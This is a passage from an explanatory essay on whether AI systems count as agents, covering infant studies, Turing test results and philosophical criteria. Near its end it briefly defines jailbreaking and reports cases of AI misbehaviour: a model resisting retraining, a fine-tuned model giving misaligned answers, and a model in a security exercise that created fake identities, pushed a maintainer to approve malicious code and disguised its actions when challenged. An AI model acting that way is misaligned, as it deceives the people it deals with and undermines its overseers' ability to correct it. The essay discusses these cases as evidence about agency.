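| Ball returned to its box, then an exchange | Variable | 13.0 | 11.9 |
| | Identical | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Ball returned to its box, no exchange | Variable | 8.0 | 12.3 |
| | Identical | 8.8 | 13.2 |

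The differences were significant in the first row and the last two. The first experiment came out as the hypothesis predicts. The second is harder to explain, because the ball was where the first shape had left it, and infants might have expected the shape to go there whatever the tones were. Tauzin and Gergely suggest that an exchange with nothing relevant to convey confused the infants, who stopped assuming that the shape still wanted the ball. The third experiment supports this, because infants did expect the shape to go to the ball when there was no exchange. But Tauzin and Gergely arrived at this explanation only after seeing the results of the second experiment.

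The 2021 study measured agency attribution more directly, in 144 infants aged about 10 months. It repeated the variable and identical conditions, with 48 infants in each, and added a third in which no reply repeated any earlier tone. One of the shapes then appeared alone between two objects and turned towards one of them, six times. An eye tracker recorded where the infants looked during the last second of each video. Tauzin and Gergely reasoned that infants who saw the shape as an agent would look at the object it had turned towards.

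Only the infants in the variable condition did so. They scored 0.060 for that object and −0.009 for the other, on a scale that corrects for where infants looked before the first turn. The scores were 0.013 and 0.024 after identical signals, and 0.023 and 0.021 after unpredictable ones, and neither difference was significant.

However, only the 48 infants in the unpredictable condition were new. The other 96 came from the same researchers' earlier study, *Variability of signal sequences in turn-taking exchanges* (2019). The researchers therefore already knew two of the three results when they predicted that attribution would peak at medium predictability. The earlier study also included a single shape that produced varied tones by itself, and infants did not follow its turn.

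### How much of a reply is new

Information theory gives a way to measure what the three kinds of exchange have in common and where they differ. If a reply can take four equally likely forms, it carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because identifying it takes two yes-or-no questions. This total has two parts:

information in the reply = information shared with the first signal + new information

Suppose the first signal narrows the four forms to two. This settles one of the two questions in advance, so 1 bit is shared and 1 bit is new.

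| Reply | Forms still possible after the first signal | Shared bits | New bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Partly dependent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Tauzin and Gergely argue that agents who interact for a purpose need replies that depend on what came before but also add something new, so neither copying nor replying at random is enough. A predator that exactly mirrored its prey's movements would never get any closer, and one that moved at random would get closer only by luck.

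The unpredictable condition did not quite match the last row of the table, because its replies never repeated a tone and so the first signal ruled out some possible replies. With four possible tones, a reply that could not repeat the tone it answered would have been one of three, leaving log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 new bits and 0.42 shared ones. This probably made little difference to infants who heard only 12 exchanges.

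Two things can share information in this way without either meaning anything. A program that repeated the first tone it received and picked the other two at random would produce the cue. The shapes in the experiments were drawings following a script, so if the infants took them for agents, they were wrong. The cue may still have been good evidence for most of human history, because before people built machines that could reply, a partly predictable answer nearly always came from an animal or a person. An echo repeats a shout exactly, and the wind is unaffected by it.

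### How reliable the infant studies are

*Infants' Expectations About the Kinds of Distal Effects Communicative Actions Can Induce*, a later study by Tauzin, Körtvélyesi and colleagues, tested what infants expect messages to do. A shape chased six balls behind a screen and then made a sound. When the screen came down, the balls stood in two rows. Infants of about 13 months looked longer if the shape had repeated a click (14.4 seconds) than if it had produced varied tones like those it had earlier exchanged with a partner (10.6 seconds). When the shape had instead pushed six inert blocks behind the screen, infants looked longer after the tones (12.6 seconds) than after the clicks (9.5 seconds). There was no significant difference when the blocks stayed where they were.

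Tauzin and colleagues conclude that infants expect messages to affect what agents do but not what objects do. If so, children who cannot yet talk already use something like the criterion that only agents respond to messages. But blocks that line up by themselves ought to surprise infants after any sound. The researchers suggest that infants form no particular expectations about sounds that don't communicate, which is possible but needs a separate test. The two kinds of shape also differed in several ways, including how they looked, what sounds they made and whether a partner had answered them. Each of the four experiments had only 20 infants.

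Infants may also follow a turn without taking anything for an agent. According to *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, six-month-olds follow a person's gaze after she has caught their attention just by shivering or nodding. The shape's turn was the same in all three conditions of the 2021 study, so the turn cannot explain the difference. But infants attend longer to moderately predictable events than to very predictable or unpredictable ones, so the variable exchange may simply have kept them more alert. The result with the single shape is some evidence against this, though one shape sounding tones alone may be less interesting than two taking turns. Beier and Carey (2013) argued that contingent response is not enough for infants who only watch others interact, and that the social context guides them too.

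No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of the 2018 or 2021 study, successful or failed. A related finding, that two-year-olds look in advance to where somebody with a false belief will search, has failed to replicate. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) tested 160 children with the original materials, working with two of the original authors, and found no evidence that the children anticipated the action. That study measured where children looked beforehand, not how long they looked afterwards, so it does not refute Tauzin and Gergely. But Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) warned that small samples and single trials make infant studies of mind-reading vulnerable to spurious findings, and this applies to groups of 20. In the 2018 study, the researchers excluded 53 of the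 173 infants they tested, mostly because of fussiness or technical failures.

### Chatbots and the Turing test

A chatbot supplies the cue in full, because nearly everything it writes depends partly on the user's message and adds something the user could not have predicted. Suppose someone asks a building's chatbot which of four exits to use and mentions that she is in the east wing, which has two of them. Her message narrows the sensible replies from four to two, and the chatbot's answer picks one. The cue is therefore almost useless for determining whether a chatbot is an agent, since a chatbot would produce it either way.

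Even simple programs can give the impression of a mind. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, used fixed rules to turn users' statements into questions, and some users thought it understood them. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to see a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds.

Alan Turing devised the best-known test of whether people can tell a program from a person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The table shows how often judges chose the program as the person across 1,023 games.

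| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges in both groups picked it as the human over the real person significantly more than half the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used an easier version of the test, in which each judge talked to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans.

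Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of humanlikeness, which is not the same as agency. A dog or an intelligent alien would fail it. Judges mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. They most often cited style, such as a typing error, as the reason for their verdict. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

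The persona is the best evidence that these verdicts don't track agency. Jones and Bergen told the model to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used some slang, wrote mostly in fewer than five words and never ended a sentence with a full stop. These instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing its weights, though habits like leaving out full stops are surely no part of what makes something an agent. Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is fair, but it shows only that the model could keep up a short conversation.

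Longer conversations are a better test. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever observe that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but not with current language models. Freire and colleagues object that models become less accurate in long conversations, and that more consistent ones might only strengthen the illusion. Still, ELIZA's replies break down under questioning because its rules use little of what the user says. A program that keeps giving suitable answers to new questions must be sensitive to much more of their content, though this doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

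Appearance and culture also influence what people see as an agent. In *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, infants treated a humanoid robot as a possible partner but attributed agency more readily to a human. Freire and colleagues cite research in which belief in spirits made East Asian participants more likely to attribute thought to robots and Western participants more likely to attribute emotion to them.

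### Whether people confer agency on things

Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is a property of an individual model. They cite an experiment in which some people who had talked to ChatGPT regarded it as an agent and others did not. They think researchers should ask when people treat a system as an agent, rather than whether it is one.

Timaite and Castelle draw on linguistic anthropology, which describes agency along two dimensions. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame one's behaviour, and that one can have a right or a duty to do something. They compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s and found that all six included some flexibility, but only one included any accountability. They also ask whether users would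 blame an AI agent for a failure, consider it answerable, or give it a gift and expect one in return. Since these questions still sound absurd, Timaite and Castelle conclude that there is much discussion of agents in AI but little actual agency.

They also criticise experiments on deception in which researchers tell a model what it "wants" to achieve. In their view, such instructions already treat the model as an agent, so researchers unsurprisingly find one. This objection is hasty, because giving someone a goal does not guarantee that she will pursue it, let alone find a new way when the obvious one fails. An experimenter can check whether a model pursues the goal and finds new ways to reach it.

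The main reply to Timaite and Castelle is that attributions can be mistaken. Someone who calls out to a voice behind a door and then finds a recording will say that she was wrong to think anybody was there, not that the recording was an agent until she opened the door. Timaite and Castelle can answer that one person's impression isn't enough, because they expect AI agency to make sense only when people consistently hold systems accountable or the law enforces this.

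But a whole society can hold the wrong things to account. Courts in ancient Athens tried stones and other objects that had killed people, and had them thrown beyond the border. If being held accountable were enough for agency, those stones would have been agents in Athens. Timaite and Castelle can exclude them because a stone has no flexibility. Yet whether something can control its behaviour and anticipate reactions depends largely on the thing itself, and people can be wrong about that.

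Their view is more convincing about permission and blame. California has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to drive on its roads. These decisions determine where the cars may drive and help determine who is held responsible for an accident, but withdrawing permission does not change how a car detects a pedestrian or decides to brake.

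## The criteria applied to six artificial systems

Most of the seven views make agency depend on the machine itself, although people decide who is responsible for what it does. The table below applies all seven views to six systems. The sound switch and the keyword detector are the ones in the building. The trained controller has learned by reinforcement to open a damper so that its fan can clear smoke. The planner is the evacuation controller, which uses a model that its engineers wrote to calculate how many people would escape through each exit. The language model answers one question, such as which exit to use, and then stops. The language-model agent is the program that runs the building.

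"Yes" and "no" are the answers that follow from each view's own criterion, whether or not the criterion is right. "Disputed" means that people who accept something like the criterion disagree about such systems, or that the answer depends on an unsettled question. The columns on nonnomic properties (those that appear in no law of nature) and on form concern representation and understanding, so they are relevant to agency only if agency requires these.

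| System | Controlled by information | Responds to nonnomic properties | Meaning explains its responses | Handles more than form | Maintains itself | Acts for reasons | Best explained as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound switch | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Keyword detector | No | Disputed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Trained controller | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Disputed |
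| Planner | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Language model, one prompt | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

### Where the verdicts divide

The columns for Searle's view and enactivism contain only "no", but neither view rules out artificial agents altogether. Searle accepted that a device with a brain's causal powers could understand, and enactivists hope to build machines that maintain themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail to be autonomous agents because of how they work, not because people made them.

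The trained controller does better than the planner on Dretske's view but worse on the view that agents act for reasons. The controller meets Dretske's conditions because its own encounters with smoke gave its inner states control over the damper. (Dretske thought that nothing artificial could qualify, but his conditions don't support this.) The controller doesn't act for reasons, because it stores a value for each action and takes no account of what the action leads to. The planner does take account of this, but it has learned nothing. The verdicts differ even if everyone agrees on how both machines work, because Dretske's criterion concerns how a response came about, while the criterion of reasons concerns how the system chooses now. A system that learned its own model and then searched it would do well on both criteria.

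A language model that answers one prompt is a harder case for the cybernetic view. It gets no feedback from the building, but each word it writes becomes part of its input, so it can correct a mistake halfway through an answer. It is unclear whether this amounts to steering towards a goal. On Dretske's view, the verdict depends on how the model was trained. Learning to predict text seems to meet Dretske's own conditions, as learning to classify images did for AlexNet, but not Butlin's stricter ones, which require learning from later consequences.

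Giving the model tools and memory changes only one verdict in the table. The agent clearly has feedback from its surroundings, because it can open an exit, read that the exit has jammed and try another. The other criteria disputed for the model are still disputed for the agent.

Butlin raises a related doubt in *The agency in language agents*. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents have beliefs and desires. Butlin answers that these systems are not obviously agents at all, because the program around the language model in effect queries it for the next action and then carries that action out. If a person asked a consultant about every decision and always followed the advice, we might say that the consultant was making the decisions.

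A language agent's model is part of the agent, whereas a consultant is not part of the person they advise, so the comparison is a weaker objection than it seems. A person is an agent even though no single region of her brain is one. Under the conditions Butlin proposed in 2022, a language agent's status as an agent depends on whether developers trained its model on whole tasks inside the loop or only to predict text.

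### Dung's five dimensions

The table forces each view into a single verdict. Dung instead scores a system on five dimensions, some of which correspond to views in the table:

- Goal-directedness. At the minimal level, ascribing goals to the system helps to predict, understand or control what it does. At a higher level, the system represents what its actions lead to and how good those outcomes are, and calculates from both which action to take.
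- Autonomy. A minimally autonomous system starts its own activity, as animals do and ChatGPT does not. A highly autonomous one also relies on learning more than on what its designer built in, and can develop new goals.
- Efficacy, or direct effect on the world. A system has none if it only gives people information to act on, a little if it acts while a person supervises and corrects it, and a lot if it acts on the physical world without help or monitoring.
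- Planning. The system must have learned that an outcome can be worth reaching for the sake of a later one. The further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- Intentionality, or acting for reasons. It is enough for this that the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

A system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on every criterion. Dung's example is a pocket calculator, which does not seek out or maintain any state, so saying that it has the goal of calculating correctly adds nothing to a description of how it works. A robot that chose its movements at random would start its own activity and affect its surroundings, but it would not be an agent either.

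One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked. Unlike a chatbot, a program that plays a video game keeps acting without prompts, but the chatbot may come closer to reflecting on its reasons. On Dung's account, it is a mistake to insist that one must be more of an agent than the other.

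The account also gives a clearer verdict on the planner than "disputed", without losing anything Butlin pointed out. Dung replies to Butlin that searching ahead with a model shows only the higher level of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons requires more. Some calculations in the human brain, such as those that prepare a movement, also compare possible outcomes, but a person cannot reflect on them or consciously experience them, and philosophers do not usually call them the person's reasons. On this account, the planner scores well on goal-directedness but probably has no intentionality.

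Psychologists developed a test for the higher level of goal-directedness in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, and experimenters then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses less the next time it sees the lever, before pressing has brought it the unpleasant food, its behaviour depends on the value of the outcome and not just on habit. An engineer can run the same test on a controller by changing the value of its goal.

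Efficacy is the least convincing of the five. Dung accepts that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has diminished agency, though she may score high on the other four. It seems more natural to say that she is as much an agent as before but has lost much of her power to affect the world. Similarly, if the building's owner required a guard to approve each of the program's commands, the program's efficacy would fall, although it would still choose its commands in the same way. Efficacy matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a system can do unsupervised, but it depends partly on the system's surroundings.

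Dung also uses the dimensions to ask which systems might seek power over people. A system that needs prompts, or needs people to carry out its suggestions, seems easier to stop. But Dung adds that it might still do great harm by deceiving the people it deals with, or become more autonomous and efficacious over time.

### Seven capacities and eight kinds of agency

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), a University of Michigan working paper by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, lists seven capacities of an agent. An agent can represent its surroundings and options, have goals, assign expected values to possible actions, select one, plan and monitor a sequence of actions, learn when results differ from expectations, and do all this more or less independently. A system may have each capacity to any degree.

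A motion-sensitive light switch has only the most basic feature of agency, a fixed response to a stimulus, and Chai and Railton do not think it has much agency. But they see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent if it learns a map of the room and turns itself on when dust builds up. They compare it to a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle. Dust drifting around the room may follow a similar path to the vacuum cleaner's, but nothing in the dust organises its movement around a task.

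Chai and Railton group these capacities together because they support each other. A system that acts on expectations tests them with every action, and what it learns improves its later actions. This explains why agency might have evolved along with intelligence. It doesn't show that a system with only some of the capacities has a small degree of agency, and an enactivist would say that the larva, unlike the vacuum cleaner, has something at stake.

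Dung makes direct effects on the world a separate requirement for agency, but Chai and Railton don't. They describe an assistant in a pair of smart glasses that watches the wearer do a task, gives her instructions and adapts them to what she does. Because the assistant never touches anything, it has no efficacy on Dung's scale, while Chai and Railton count it as an agent that acts indirectly, through the wearer.

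*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies the agency a system would have by type rather than degree. Agency may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Fourie calls three of them conventional: the individual person as a moral agent, the individual person as a legal agent, and the corporation as a legal agent. Three others are contested, such as the moral agency of a whole nation. The remaining two, moral and legal agency for non-human individuals, are controversial, and an AI system would fall under these.

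The typology is meant to separate legal agency from moral agency. Legal agency is the ability to create or change rights and duties through one's actions. A newborn baby has little of this ability, though she is a legal person because she can hold rights. A corporation has it and can sign contracts in its own name, but philosophers disagree about whether a corporation is a moral agent. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the high standard for moral agency, but regards legal agency as an open question.

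The debate about corporations resembles the one about machines. Peter French argued that a corporation has its own intentions because its organisation chart and decision rules combine its members' actions into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that only people's minds literally contain intentions, and that others merely treat the corporation *as if* it had them. Searle would make the same distinction between a person and a computer. Courts let corporations sue before philosophers had settled this question, which supports Fourie's claim that legal agency can exist without moral agency.

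Fourie argues that advanced AI makes the separation urgent, because it can be hard to attribute what a system does to a particular person. That difficulty alone doesn't justify making the system a legal agent, because a legislature could instead hold the owner liable for whatever the system did, as some laws do for dangerous animals. Legal agency also wouldn't settle whether a machine acts in the sense at issue among the seven views, since a legislature can grant legal agency to very different kinds of things.

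### Whose goals a language-model agent pursues

If the building's program gets everyone out, its behaviour was organised around a goal, but one that somebody gave it. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, as when a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and that the systems choose only the steps for reaching them. Formosa and colleagues treat such pre-programmed objectives as a reason to deny that current systems have genuine agency, whereas Chai and Railton think these objectives only limit what kind of agency a system has.

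In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett question whether language-model agents can keep to a goal at all. They argue that these agents inherit the faults of their underlying models, including unpredictability, false statements and vulnerability to "jailbreaking", in which a user finds wording that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. They also argue that external memory and tools do not make these systems normal agents.

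Unpredictability is weak evidence that a system lacks goals, because people are often inconsistent and still have them. Jailbreaking is stronger evidence, because if a stranger can replace a system's goal with a cleverly worded paragraph, that goal was hardly the system's own. People also change their goals in response to what others say, but usually because they have been given a reason to, or have been deceived about one.

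Some trained tendencies persist when the instructions change, such as the resistance to new training that Claude 3 Opus sometimes showed. Others depend on the prompt. After training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples, GPT-4o rarely gave misaligned answers unless the prompt had a feature that resembled its training, such as a Python format. The goal of a task, by contrast, usually disappears when somebody replaces the instruction. Only the trained tendencies are plausible candidates for the model's own goals, and they may be less stable than a person's.

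Systems also adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them. Fourie describes a cybersecurity exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. To pursue its goal in the exercise, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This evidence, which Fourie calls anecdotal, suggests that the model could choose means its testers had not specified, including trying to act through a person when it couldn't act directly. But the deception served the goal of the exercise, so the incident doesn't show that the model had a final goal of its own.

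A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that systems that can do long tasks will also behave as if they want things. Its examples include large new engineering projects and a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. The post calls this almost a tautology. Unforeseen obstacles arise in a long project, and a system that finishes it must have kept finding ways round them towards the same result. On the cybernetic view and the intentional stance, this is good evidence of a goal.

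Persistence does not show whose goal an agent is pursuing. A builder may spend a year on a house, through bad weather and late deliveries, because her client wants to live there. Her persistence is no evidence that she wants to live there herself. She does have goals of her own, such as earning her fee, which explain why she took the job. A language-model agent might have no such further goal. If the surrounding program prompts the model at each step for the action that would best advance the task, a model that is good at answering will complete whatever task it is given. With a different instruction in the text record, it would have worked just as persistently on something else.

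An experimenter could learn more by interfering with the task than by making it longer. She could withdraw the instruction halfway through, leave the tools available and see whether the agent carried on. If it stopped, the goal was probably only in the record. If it carried on, or resisted a new instruction to stop, training had probably given it a lasting aim. Even that result would not convince someone who thinks a goal from a trainer cannot belong to the system, because the objection is about where the goal came from, not how firmly the system keeps to it.

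### Agency and moral standing

Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, as a dog does, and not just because it matters to somebody else, as a painting might. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic or both. They conclude that AI companies have a responsibility to start taking the welfare of such systems seriously. They treat robust agency as a possible route to moral standing even for a system that might not be conscious.

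According to Dung, the dominant view is that moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. On this view, agency without experience gives a system no welfare. If smoke fills both staircases, the planner fails to reach its goal, but it feels nothing, and it is hard to see how it could be worse off. Most philosophers agree that sentience is enough for moral standing, but they agree less about whether it is necessary.

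One reason for doubt is that things can go badly for people without their feeling it. Suppose a mother dies in the fire wrongly believing that her daughter escaped. Many people would say that the mother's life went worse than she knew, because what she wanted most did not happen. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a system with real desires could have a welfare without experiencing anything. But the mother could feel joy and grief, so her case suggests only that some of what matters to a sentient being goes unfelt. This is much weaker than the claim that something can matter to a being that feels nothing.

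Defenders of agency as a route to moral standing can also require more than goals. Dung agrees that having goals in the minimal sense isn't enough, since even bacteria have them. Death is bad partly because it frustrates long-term plans, so such plans may be relevant to whether it is wrong to destroy a system, but a system could plan far ahead without its plans mattering morally. A more promising proposal, which Dung takes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, is that interests matter morally if a being can reflect on them and endorse them, because it then cares about them. Someone who thinks that only sentient beings have a welfare will reply that endorsement without feeling isn't care. The proposal would exclude the trained controller and the planner, but it would be hard to apply to the language-model agent, which can write that it endorses its goals whether or not it has reflected on them.

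If sentience is necessary for moral standing, most of the verdicts in the table have little bearing on it. Searle came to connect original meaning with consciousness, but most of the other criteria do not require experience. If agency of some kind is enough, someone also has to decide what to count. Butlin and his co-authors ask which of the things associated with a language model, if any, should count as a mind. The three answers they consider strongest are roughly a single running conversation, the character within one conversation, and the character the model shows across many. If a company ran the same model in a hundred buildings and closed one of them, the first two answers could imply that a mind had ended. On the third, the same mind would still be running the other ninety-nine.
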